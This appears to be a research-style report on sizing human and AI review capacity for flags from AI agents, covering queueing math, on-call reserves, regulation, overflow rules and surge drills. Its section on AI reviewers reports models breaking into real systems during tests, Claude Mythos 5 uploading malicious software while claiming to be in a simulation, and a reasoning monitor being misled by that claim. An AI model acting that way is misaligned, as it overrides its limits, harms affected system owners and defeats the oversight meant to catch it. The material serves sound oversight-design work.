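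Cross-trained staff can help with a surge of flags they can't judge by taking other work off the reviewers who can. *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models* (Harrison and Zeevi, 2005) describes a call center with two teams and three types of call. Each team has one type that only it can answer, and both can answer the third. An AI company might similarly have a security team and a biology team that can both review ordinary coding flags. If an attack floods the security team, the biologists can take over all the coding flags, which frees the security reviewers for the attack. The company only needs to train the biologists to review ordinary coding flags, which are the easy part of the security team's job.

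This reserve is weak because a surge often keeps everyone busy. On the day of a model release, the engineers who know the new model best are probably fixing it, and the incident team may want them too. A company should therefore count toward the reserve only employees whose own work can wait on such a day.

Contractors cost little until they are called in, but they need access to confidential logs. The people who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 were contractors at data-labeling firms, so a hurried expansion of access could itself cause an incident. New contractors also take up reviewers' time with questions when reviewers are busiest. The company can avoid some of these problems by vetting and training contractors beforehand and giving them a few real flags to review every month.

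### AI reviewers and the search of 481 million transcripts

AI reviewers can handle surges too large for human reviewers. In 2026, Anthropic had to find out how often its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30.

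To disclose the first three incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed all of those.

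Claude flagged the same four incidents as severe, and no others. This is encouraging because known incidents work like planted test cases, and Claude caught them all. But there were only four, all from tests that one outside partner built, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Claude would recognize a kind of incident nobody had seen before.

The model under review can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type of monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the fact, caught two but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true.

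A second AI reviewer may make many of the same mistakes as the first, even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

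These percentages don't carry over directly to oversight, where a reviewer often has only two verdicts to choose from, so two mistaken reviewers necessarily agree. The important question is how often both are wrong about the same flag. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both, and the second reviewer prevents far fewer misses than a company that assumed independence would expect.

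Changing what the reviewer sees may help more than switching vendors. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognize that the systems were real. A company could therefore have one AI reviewer read the full log and another read only the actions and their results, to reduce the influence of the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, also caught the behavior reliably.

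Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. After a capability jump, an older AI reviewer might similarly raise more false alarms about a more capable agent, just when people have the least time to check them.

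People still have to judge the serious cases. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, and the agent actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A faster first search would not have shortened that analysis or METR's separate investigation, which has an initial term of eight weeks.

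AI reviewers therefore need a human reserve behind them. Suppose flags double to 80 an hour and AI reviewers correctly clear 70% of them. The remaining 24 flags an hour are harder and take 24 minutes each, which keeps 9.6 people busy, so the team of ten can just keep up. If flags rise tenfold to 400 an hour, the same AI reviewers leave work for 48 people.

### How much capacity to add

A pipeline needs more review capacity than the average load requires, but enough capacity for every possible surge would cost too much. The newsvendor rule is a way to choose an amount in between. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Each extra paper costs money but earns money only if someone buys it.

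Harrison and Zeevi applied the rule to call centers with uncertain demand. For a review team, it says to add capacity until

P(load > *C*) = *c*/*v*

Here *C* is the team's capacity, *c* is the cost of one more reviewer-hour, and *v* is the loss that hour prevents if there is work for it. The left side is the chance that the company needs more capacity than it has. An extra hour prevents an expected loss of *v* times that chance, so it is worth buying if this product exceeds *c*.

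Suppose a reviewer-hour costs $100 and covers five flags, and one flag in 500 marks an action that will cause a $200,000 loss unless someone reviews it in time. Reviewing five flags in time then prevents an average of $2,000 in losses (5/500 × $200,000). The company should add reviewers until the chance of a shortfall drops to 5% ($100/$2,000).

| Share of flags that hide a $200,000 loss | Value of a reviewer-hour | Shortfall to accept |
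|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $2,000 | 5% of the time |
| 1 in 2,500 | $400 | 25% of the time |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | Break-even |
| 1 in 50,000 | $20 | No human capacity pays |

If only one flag in 50,000 hides such a loss, an hour of human review costs $100 and prevents $20 of losses on average. It is then not worth keeping spare human reviewers for surges, or having people read these flags on ordinary days. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* reaches the same result for call centers, which should install no capacity if it costs more than the penalty it avoids. The company needs a better filter or a cheaper reviewer. If an AI reviewer costs 50 cents per flag and catches half of the harmful actions, reviewing five flags costs $2.50 and prevents $10 of losses on average.

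To turn the 5% into a number of reviewers, the company also needs to know how much its load varies. Suppose the arrival rate follows a bell curve with an average of 40 flags an hour and a standard deviation of 12, or 30% of the average. The rate then exceeds 60 flags an hour about 5% of the time, so the company needs 12 reviewers. The next table compares the expected costs per hour, assuming one flag in 500 hides a loss.

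| Reviewers | Pay | Expected loss from unreviewed flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $544 | $1,544 |
| 11 | $1,100 | $243 | $1,343 |
| 12 | $1,200 | $95 | $1,295 |
| 13 | $1,300 | $33 | $1,333 |
| 14 | $1,400 | $10 | $1,410 |

Having one reviewer too many or too few raises the total cost by only 3–4%. Having two too few raises it by 19%, compared with 9% for two too many. A company that is unsure should therefore choose the larger team.

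A variation of 30% is realistic for some services. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* includes a year of data from a European bank's call center. On weekday mornings, the number of calls varied by 22–34% around its average for that day of the week. If calls had arrived independently at random, the number would have varied by less than 4%. Most of the variation came from busy and quiet days that the averages didn't predict.

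The rule ignores ordinary random variation in when flags arrive. The same paper shows that this hardly matters if the uncertainty about the average load, as a fraction of that load, is larger than 1/√*a*, where *a* is the number of reviewers the average load keeps busy. In one of its examples, the load averaged 75 and was uncertain by 19%. The rule gave 87 servers, two fewer than the best number, and cost 0.2% more than necessary. When the load was known to be 75, the rule gave eight servers too few and cost 6.6% more than necessary.

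In the example with ordinary load for eight reviewers, 1/√8 is 35%, slightly more than the assumed 30%, so both kinds of variation matter. Adding the two variances gives roughly 14 reviewers instead of 12. Small teams should generally treat the newsvendor result as a minimum.

The value of a reviewer-hour is harder to estimate than its cost, and three choices can change it a lot.

- **Which flags go unread.** If reviewers take the most suspicious flags first, a shortage leaves only the least suspicious ones. If one in 5,000 of those hides a loss, instead of one in 500, the last reviewer-hour is worth $200 and the company should accept a shortfall half the time.
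- **How long a review remains useful.** The calculation counts a flag as too late if nobody reads it within its hour. If a review the next morning would still prevent most of the damage, the team can catch up in quiet hours and needs fewer people.
- **Whether the action waits.** If the company holds flagged actions until someone reviews them, the loss to put into the formula is mostly the cost of idle agents and late work.

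Ranking flags well can replace part of the reserve, but only if the ranking still works during the surge. After a capability jump, the flags ranked least suspicious may be the ones the monitor scores least reliably. A cautious company would use the average value of a flag in its calculation until it has checked a sample of the low-ranked flags.

### Standing staff or people on call

A standing reviewer costs $100 an hour whether or not there is work. Suppose an on-call reviewer gets a retainer of $20 an hour for being available, plus $200 for each hour worked. If the company needs that person a share *p* of the time, the average cost per hour is

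$20 + $200 × *p*

On-call staff cost $30 if the company needs them 5% of the time and $60 if it needs them 20% of the time. At 40% they cost $100, the same as a regular reviewer, so they are cheaper only if the company needs them less often than that. Above 40%, it should hire another regular reviewer.

If surges are too rare, even the retainer isn't worth paying. An on-call reviewer prevents $2,000 × *p* in losses on average, which exceeds the cost if *p* is more than about 1.1%. Standing staff pay for themselves only if the company needs them at least 5% of the time, so on-call staff can cover rarer surges. Suppose load doubles in 3% of hours. Averaged over every hour of the year, standing reviewers would cost $100 an hour and save $60, while on-call reviewers would save the same amount for $26.

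The company can combine standing and on-call reviewers. With the earlier bell curve, and ignoring random variation for simplicity, it would have nine reviewers on duty and four on call. It would need the first of the four about a third of the time and the last about 5% of the time. Pay averages about $1,120 an hour, compared with $1,200 for twelve standing reviewers. The expected loss falls from $95 to $33 because the company can use up to thirteen people. Pay and expected loss together are about 11% lower.

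Hospitals similarly choose between scheduling nurses weeks ahead and calling in extra nurses at higher pay shortly before a shift. In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong work out when to use each option.

| Costs | Whom to employ |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of staff cost more than the losses they prevent | Nobody |
| Last-minute staff cost no more than scheduled staff, and less than the losses | Only last-minute staff |
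| Last-minute staff cost more than the losses, scheduled staff less | Only scheduled staff |
| Scheduled staff cost less than last-minute staff, who cost less than the losses | Both |

In the last case, without a retainer, the hospital should schedule enough nurses that the chance of calling in more equals the cost of a scheduled nurse divided by the cost of a last-minute one. If these costs are $100 and $200, the chance is 50%. In the company's case, the $20 retainer lowers it to 40%. In simulations based on a New York emergency department, Hu and colleagues found that their method could cut annual staffing costs by 10–16%, or $2–3 million, while patients still got timely care.

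They also prove that last-minute staff save the most when demand varies more than random arrivals would explain. If demand varies only by chance, the savings are small because the hospital can't forecast which shifts will be busy. An AI company whose surges follow model releases and attack campaigns probably has demand that varies more than chance would explain.

The decision to call people in has to be quick. Yang and Shen (2026), in *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate*, run all the simulations in advance and put the results in a table, so that a manager only needs to look up the current load. In a nurse-staffing case based on real data, this cost 8–13% less than an existing advanced method. A simple version for the company with nine reviewers on duty would be:

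| Flags per hour | On-call reviewers to bring in |
|---|---|
| Up to 45 | 0 |
| 46–50 | 1 |
| 51–55 | 2 |
| 56–60 | 3 |
| More than 60 | 4 |

These limits assume that reviewers can be busy all the time without a queue forming, so a real team should call people somewhat earlier.

Yang and Shen assume that on-call staff are as fast and accurate as regular staff, which may make them look better than they are. If an on-call reviewer gets through only three flags an hour instead of five, the retainer and pay for the same amount of work rise by two thirds, and on-call staff are cheaper only if the company needs them less than 20% of the time. On-call staff are likely to slow down if they rarely review flags, so the company should budget for regular practice.

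Both papers' main models also assume that managers know exactly how large the coming load will be when they call people in. Real forecasts are less accurate. In *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, a later study of an emergency department, Hu, Chan and colleagues report an average forecast error of 13.4% for the early forecast and 12.1% for the one just before the shift. The method still reduced staffing costs by $162 an hour without reducing the number of patients treated. But the forecast improved only slightly, which suggests that waiting doesn't always yield much better information. An AI company knows its own release dates, so it can schedule people for those days without waiting for the queue to grow.

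### Three objections to a reserve

Nobody knows how large the next surge will be, and past data may be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. A company can still calculate how often it would have to need an extra reviewer to justify the expense. At the prices in the example, a standing reviewer pays off if the company needs that person for more than about eight hours in a week of round-the-clock operation. An on-call reviewer pays off above about 97 hours a year, or roughly one eight-hour surge a month. A manager may be able to judge whether surges are that frequent without predicting their size.

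The 5% rule works less well if surges are rare but severe. Suppose the load is 40 flags an hour most of the time and 80 during surges. If surges take up 6% of the time, the rule requires enough standing reviewers for all 80 flags, but if they take up 4%, it requires none beyond the ordinary team. A small error in estimating how often surges occur can therefore change the standing team from eight reviewers to sixteen. On-call staff make the choice less sensitive to this error because they are worth having in both cases. The company would save money on most days and still have sixteen people available.

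After a lasting rise in review load, past surge frequencies no longer apply. On-call reviewers in constant use cost $220 an hour each, including the retainer, compared with $100 for a regular reviewer. That is about $88,000 more a month for each position the company staffs around the clock. An on-call reserve can cover the months it takes to hire and train regular reviewers, but it is an expensive substitute for them.

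The objection that routine work absorbs slack applies mainly to standing staff. In overloaded security centers, spare analysts soon start reading the alerts that nobody had time for. On-call staff are harder to absorb because each hour they work costs another $200 and someone has to approve it. If the company calls a person in more than 40% of the time, it has a clear reason to hire.

Managers can also easily mistake standing slack for waste. Harrison and Zeevi point out that when managers have to fix staffing in advance, even the best possible decision will usually leave a call center clearly overstaffed or clearly understaffed. In the example, the twelve reviewers have spare capacity about 95% of the time. After several quiet weeks, a manager might reasonably want to cut two of them, but should first check whether the expected loss has changed, since the rule predicts quiet weeks. Idle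 reviewers may also lose some vigilance, which is another reason to give them the interruptible work described earlier.

The third objection, that no affordable reserve covers a tenfold surge, is correct. At 400 flags an hour, the company would need 80 reviewers just to keep up. If such surges total ten hours a year, a particular on-call reviewer has about a 0.1% chance of being useful for one in any given hour. That reviewer prevents an average of $2.30 in losses per hour and costs at least $20, so the newsvendor rule leads to the same conclusion.

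A reserve of human reviewers doesn't help for long in such a surge either. Ten reviewers can keep the wait for a new flag under four hours for only the first 34 minutes, and sixteen can do so for an hour. AI reviewers can do more, as Anthropic's search showed, but the company also has to decide which actions to stop when neither people nor software can judge them in time.

A smaller reserve can still help, because twofold surges are probably much more common than tenfold ones, and the same four people on call can handle part of each. It makes sense to add people to the reserve only until the next person would cost more than the losses they would prevent, even if larger surges remain possible.

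### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't require spare reviewers for surges. Its main rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A software company's coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk just because it writes code.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use high-risk AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no number of reviewers or maximum waiting time, and its duties don't limit a deployer's freedom to organize its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. A provider could presumably specify minimum staffing in its instructions, but the article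 doesn't require it to.

"Necessary support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to do the work properly, so a regulator might object if one trained person had to approve thousands of decisions a day. But that objection would be about whether oversight is real in general, and a company could meet the requirement on ordinary days without any reserve.

The Act does set a fixed number of people in one case. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* quotes the Article 14 rule that at least two qualified people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doubles the human work per case, so a surge in identifications creates twice as much extra review, but it doesn't require anyone to be on standby.

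Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk as the Act defines it. A long review queue may not be reason enough by itself, but if the system is safe only because people check its decisions, a company that can no longer check them may have to stop using it. The Act therefore gives a company some legal reason to plan for overload, but the company can pause the system instead of paying for more staff.

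These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the revised *Article 113*, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in employment and credit. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

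Companies may be tempted to prepare only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organizational chart as evidence that they have assigned human oversight. Such a chart can show who is responsible, but not how many flags those people can review in an hour or who would help them.

British rules for online platforms come closer to a duty to plan for surges. In its code on illegal content, the communications regulator Ofcom recommends that large platforms, and those with several kinds of risk, set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. They should provide enough resources to meet these targets, allowing for the likelihood that outside events will significantly increase demand. The code doesn't prescribe a number of moderators, but a platform that staffed only for its average day would struggle to show that it had followed this advice.

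Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (June 2026) would go further by having certain platforms name a crisis response team in advance and choose the warning signs that would activate it. The team's members would have to be senior enough to represent their departments. These rules cover illegal posts, not the actions of AI agents, but an AI company could use the same approach. It would set a target for how quickly and accurately it reviews flags, then show that its regular team and reserve can meet that target in a surge of a stated size.

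## Deciding what happens when the reserve runs out, and testing it

Any reserve can run out. Suppose flags in the running example reach five times their normal rate, and all ten regular and six on-call reviewers are working. They can review 80 of the 200 flags that arrive each hour, so the other 120 go unread. If the company hasn't decided beforehand what happens to those 120, the reviewers will have to decide under pressure, and may close flags after a glance.

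### Six overflow rules

The table compares six rules the company could choose from. It assumes that one flag in 100 marks real harm, so two harmful cases arrive each hour.

| Rule | Who bears the cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause the AI | Users and the company, who lose its work | Harm from actions it took before the pause |
| Hold flagged actions | Users whose agents wait, mostly because of false alarms | Harm that the monitor doesn't flag |
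| Review the gravest first | People affected by cases that the monitor underrates | Harmful cases with low scores |
| Review a random sample | Everyone affected, equally | 60% of harmful cases, or 1.2 an hour |
| Raise the flagging threshold | The same people as under "gravest first" | Harmful cases below the new threshold, with no trace in the queue |
| Let the rest pass | Whoever the AI harms | Every harmful case that reviewers don't reach |

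Holding every flagged action prevents the most harm from those actions, but over eight hours it would leave 960 tasks waiting to stop about ten harmful actions. That may be worthwhile for irreversible actions, but hardly for code changes that a colleague can undo. Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage, for example if it has deleted an old database but not yet filled the new one.

If reviewers only have time for 40% of the flags, a random sample will catch 40% of the harmful cases among them on average. Reviewing the 40% that the monitor scores as most serious will catch more if they contain more than 40% of the harmful cases. A decent monitor should easily do this for familiar kinds of harm, but it may not for a new model or a well-informed attacker.

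The company can combine the two rules. It could spend 90% of review time on the highest scores and 10% on a random sample of the rest. At eight sampled flags an hour, the sample would contain 64 flags after eight hours. If 5% of the low-scoring flags are harmful, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is 47%. So the sample would very likely reveal a serious failure of the ranking within a shift, but it could easily miss a small one.

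Raising the threshold has much the same effect as reviewing the most serious flags first, since both leave low-scoring flags unread. Sending reviewers fewer flags may help, since in the simulation from *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tiring reviewers let the fewest dangerous actions through when they got only some of the cases. But a team can get the same benefit by ranking its flags and stopping at a safe number per hour. The unread flags then stay in the queue, where managers can count them and someone can read them after the surge. The main exception is when a fault in the monitor produces many copies of one obvious false alarm. The company can filter those out, keep them in a separate file and check a sample.

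If nobody chooses a rule for when the reserve runs out, the remaining actions often go through without review. This can be sensible for minor actions that are easy to reverse, but the company should make that choice before the surge.

### When slowing the AI can replace slack

Slowing the AI reduces the number of new flags, so it can do the same job as extra reviewers. Suppose the company's own agents produce *u* flags an hour, outsiders cause another *v*, and the team can review *C*. The team keeps up if the company runs its agents at this fraction of their current speed:

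(*C* − *v*)/*u*

Say the load doubles to 80 flags an hour, of which 60 come from the company's agents and 20 from outsiders. The ten regular reviewers can handle 50, so the company has to run its agents at half speed. In the fivefold surge, suppose attackers and other outsiders cause 160 of the 200 flags. Even if the company pauses all its agents, 160 flags an hour still arrive, twice what all sixteen reviewers can handle.

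For a company that watches only its own coding agents, slowing them may well be cheaper than keeping a reserve. Suppose the load doubles for eight hours once a month. At the pay assumed earlier, keeping six reviewers on call and using them for that surge costs about $97,000 a month. Slowing the agents enough to cut flags from 80 to 50 an hour would instead lose three hours' worth of their work. The reserve is then worth its price only if that work is worth more than $97,000, or possibly if the agents are doing something that can't be delayed, such as repairing a security hole.

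The company can limit a surge from outside users by refusing new accounts or restricting how much each account may do, but this also affects honest customers. Attackers can also switch accounts, as they did in the distillation campaigns against Claude. If pauses are automatic, attackers can shut down the service by deliberately setting off enough flags, so pauses should apply first to the accounts or agents that cause the surge. A company with many outside users also needs more human or AI review capacity than one that can simply slow down its own agents.

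### Two proposals for limiting review load

Reid and colleagues intend their maximum load per reviewer to be binding, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Once the load exceeds a limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They propose this for systems in which one organization governs every agent and can therefore slow them all.

They also list what to measure:

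- how old the waiting cases are
- how many approvals reviewers give per hour
- how long reviewers keep each case open
- how often the agents' work goes to a person
- how often reviewers overrule an agent
- how many planted errors reviewers catch

The measurements matter because overload can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through, as Reid and colleagues warn. They give no numbers for the limits, so each company has to find its own, for example by planting test cases at different review loads.

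*Flow-by-Flow* instead puts a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week for a whole office. Reviewers give each case the time it needs, and unfinished work waits until the next week. If the cases admitted in period *t* need *A*ₜ hours of review and the cap is *K*, the backlog *Q* changes as follows:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *Q*ₜ + *A*ₜ − *K*)

Review time can never exceed *K*, so the cap protects reviewers from having to rush, but it doesn't by itself prevent long waits. The stability condition is that over any run of consecutive periods, admitted work exceeds the total cap for those periods by at most a fixed amount *B*. The backlog then never exceeds its starting size plus *B*. If the long-run average of admitted work per period exceeds the cap, the backlog grows without limit.

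For the team of ten and the eight-hour doubling described earlier, *B* is 48 hours of work, or 240 flags. If a second such surge begins 12 hours after the first ends, *B* rises to 72 hours.

If demand keeps growing, the institution must either admit an ever smaller share of cases or accept a growing queue. At 30% growth a year, an office that starts at its cap can admit 27% of cases after five years and 7% after ten. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests quotas or lotteries for choosing which cases to admit.

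Under the proposal, people who exceed their allowance, or whose submissions are unusually long or complex, also have to spend time for each extra submission. In one version, they wait at an office that checks their identity. With a base time of two hours, a submission that scores eight times the complexity limit would require a 16-hour wait. *Flow-by-Flow* presents the waiting rule only to show that its requirements can be met together, and doesn't recommend the rule as it stands.

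*Flow-by-Flow* acknowledges that its proposal raises considerable fairness problems. Waiting is harder for people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, while rich applicants can hire others to wait. Identity checks also create personal data that many journals, for instance, have never needed. The proposal would keep only a pseudonymous record, for as long as audits require, and would exempt some urgent matters from the delay.

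It is uncertain how long such a system would delay overload. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if people learned to get around the complexity score within about six years. A limit on submissions per verified person and the cap on review time were more robust.

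Two of the proposal's features fit AI oversight poorly. First, reviewers take cases in order of arrival, because the proposal is meant for patent offices and journals that want to control volume without judging content. An AI company already has risk scores and should not leave a dangerous flag waiting behind 240 harmless ones. Second, the proposal caps review time. A patent application usually does no harm while it waits, but an agent's action may, so a cap is safe only if the company holds dangerous actions or slows the agents when the cap is reached.

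Limiting the number of items submitted for review can also make each item larger. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that when the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims without giving up breadth of protection. If a company limits how many commands an agent can run, the agent may put fifty commands into one script, which takes longer to review than a single command. The company should limit expected review time as well as the number of actions.

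### What happened when arXiv and STOC set limits

Two academic institutions tried simple limits in the autumn of 2026. The first was arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check whether submissions belong there. In September 2026 it received 40,363 papers, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out new rules.

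Submissions rose despite the limit, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is too little to show what would have happened without the limit.

The limit applies to each person, so the total can still grow if more people submit. If everyone kept to it, the October papers came from at least 21,076 submitters. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

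The limit may still have helped the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors sent many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026). If the limit mainly stopped those authors, moderators could have less work even with more papers. arXiv would have to publish moderation hours or waiting times to show whether this happened.

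Rejected papers also count toward the two because, as 闻乐 (2026) explains in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, a paper takes up moderators' time whether or not they accept it. An AI company could similarly count every flag that needs review against a customer's allowance, though it should restore the allowance used by false alarms that were the monitor's fault.

Productive researchers bear much of the burden of submission limits. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, even though people who work with AI can honestly produce results much faster than before. The same objection applies to slowing AI agents to protect review, because some of the work this stops would have been good.

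The second institution was the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It limited each author to five papers for its 2027 edition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without measures to curb the growth. In early November, STOC listed 1,665 submissions.

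The committee has 99 members, so the number of papers per member rose from about eight to 17. A limit of five papers per author could not have guaranteed a manageable total, since 400 people could submit 2,000 papers without breaking it. The limit probably affected few authors, and those with a good reason could ask for an exception, according to STOC's call for papers.

STOC also required a video of 20 to 30 minutes for every paper, in which a human author explains the work. This resembles the idea in *Flow-by-Flow* that each submission should take a person some time. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC treats papers without a video by November 16 as withdrawn, so the final number may be lower than 1,665. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That can save a lot of reading, at the risk of losing a good paper whose author explains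 it badly.

Neither institution limited the total amount of work it admitted. Limits per person mainly prevent a few people from taking most of the reviewers' time, and they work less well if many people each send a little more. An AI company would have the same problem with limits per account. The distillation campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A limit of 100 would have cut the total for the 24,000 accounts to 2.4 million exchanges, but the attackers could have opened more accounts. To be sure review keeps up, the company has to limit the total amount of work it admits and decide which work waits.

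### A plan for the 40-an-hour team

A written plan lets people act quickly during a surge because they don't have to argue about who has authority. The following example assumes that ten reviewers are on duty, that six more are on call and need three hours to start, and that the company already holds flagged irreversible actions.

| Backlog | Action | Who may order it | When to return to normal |
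|---|---|---|---|
| 25 flags, or a half-hour wait | Drop interruptible work, call the six on-call reviewers, read the 20 newest flags to find the cause | Shift lead | Fewer than 10 flags for an hour |
| 100 flags, or a two-hour wait | Pause low-priority agents, review the gravest flags first, keep a tenth of review time for a random sample | Incident manager on duty | Fewer than 25 flags for an hour |
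| 200 flags, or a four-hour wait | Pause all the company's agents, restrict the outside accounts that cause the most flags | Incident manager, or software if nobody answers within 15 minutes | Fewer than 25 flags for an hour and a known cause, then restart a quarter of the agents at a time |

The first trigger should be high enough that random variation rarely sets it off. Under the Erlang C assumptions, a backlog of 25 or more occurs by chance about 0.15% of the time, or roughly 14 hours a year. A trigger of 10 would be too low, because the backlog would reach it more than 4% of the time.

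Each action ends only once the backlog is well below the level that triggered it. Otherwise the company might pause its agents at 100 flags, restart them at 99 and pause them again a few minutes later. The agents restart in steps because work piles up during a pause, and resuming them all at once could cause another surge, as AWS's servers did when they all tried to reconnect.

The triggers are based on 12-minute reviews. If a new model's flags take longer to review, the company should use the equivalent triggers of 5, 20 and 40 reviewer-hours.

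A backlog trigger also fails if reviewers respond to a surge by rushing. If they cut each review from 12 minutes to six, ten people can close 100 flags an hour. The load could then double without creating a backlog, and nobody would call for help. So the shift lead should also watch how long reviewers keep each flag open, which is one of the measures Reid and colleagues recommend. If the typical time falls by a third without an obvious reason, such as a batch of identical flags, the lead should respond as they would to the backlog trigger. Planted cases are a better test of quality, but their results take too long to collect during a surge.

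The people named in the plan must be able to carry it out at night. An incident manager who has to wake an executive before pausing the agents may lose an hour, which adds 150 flags in the fivefold surge. It makes sense to let many people order a pause but only a few order a restart, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to recover from than an unnoticed attack.

### Running a surge drill

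Software companies test how much traffic their systems can take before a busy day arrives. In a load test, engineers send artificial requests at the rate they expect on the busiest day and measure how long the responses take. In a stress test, they raise the rate until something fails. A review team can run both tests with old or invented flags.

The first drill doubles the normal load for eight hours, and the second multiplies it by five for three hours. The next table shows what should happen if the team follows the plan, assuming that all flags come from the company's own agents, that low-priority agents cause 40% of them, and that there is no random variation.

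| | Twofold drill | Fivefold drill |
|---|---|---|
| Drill flags added per hour | 40 | 160 |
| Backlog reaches 25 | After 50 minutes | After 10 minutes |
| Backlog reaches 100 | After 3 hours 20 minutes | After 40 minutes |
| Backlog reaches 200 | Never | After 2 hours 6 minutes |
| On-call reviewers start | After 3 hours 50 minutes | After 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Backlog falls below 25 | After about 6 hours 10 minutes | After about 4 hours 40 minutes |
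| Peak backlog if the ten reviewers do nothing else | 240 | 450 |

In the fivefold drill, the on-call reviewers arrive an hour after the company has paused all its agents, so they help clear the backlog but can't prevent the pause. In the twofold drill, they arrive half an hour after the company has paused the low-priority agents. Without that pause, the backlog would peak at 115 flags. A company that would rather accept a slightly longer wait than have idle agents could therefore raise the second trigger from 100 flags to 120, so that an ordinary doubling in review load wouldn't pause any agents.

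The drill should not stop customers' work. When someone orders a pause, a drill controller can send fewer drill flags, as if the agents had stopped. The company should test the real pause switch separately, on a few test agents. The controller also needs a way to remove all drill flags at once if a real emergency begins or an urgent real flag waits too long.

Drill flags should be hard to tell from real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest using synthetic failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. For old cases, they recommend working out the right answer with enough time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under normal load. The difference shows which known problems reviewers miss because they are busy. Before a release, the company should also use flags from its own tests of the new model, since flags from the old model would probably be too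 quick to review.

The team should record three results.

- **Waiting time.** The average can hide a few very long waits, so the team should also record the longest wait and the wait for the gravest flags.
- **Catch rate.** This is the share of planted harmful cases that reviewers recognize in time to act.
- **Clearing time.** The clock starts when the extra load ends.

The catch rate depends on how many planted cases reviewers open in time and how many of those they recognize. If they open half of the cases within four hours and recognize 80% of those, the catch rate is 40%. More reviewers or a better ranking would help if too few cases are opened in time. If reviewers open cases but don't recognize them, they need training, clearer logs or more time per flag.

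One drill gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If 5% of the 640 flags in the twofold drill are planted harmful cases, the team gets 32 of them, and a true catch rate of 80% could easily come out as 73% or 87%. The company could plant more, but reviewers who see many harmful cases become better at spotting them, so the measured rate would be too high. Combining the results of six or seven drills is better. Waiting and clearing times are more informative after one drill, because a single drill can show that the on-call list is out of date or that half the on-call reviewers can't log in.

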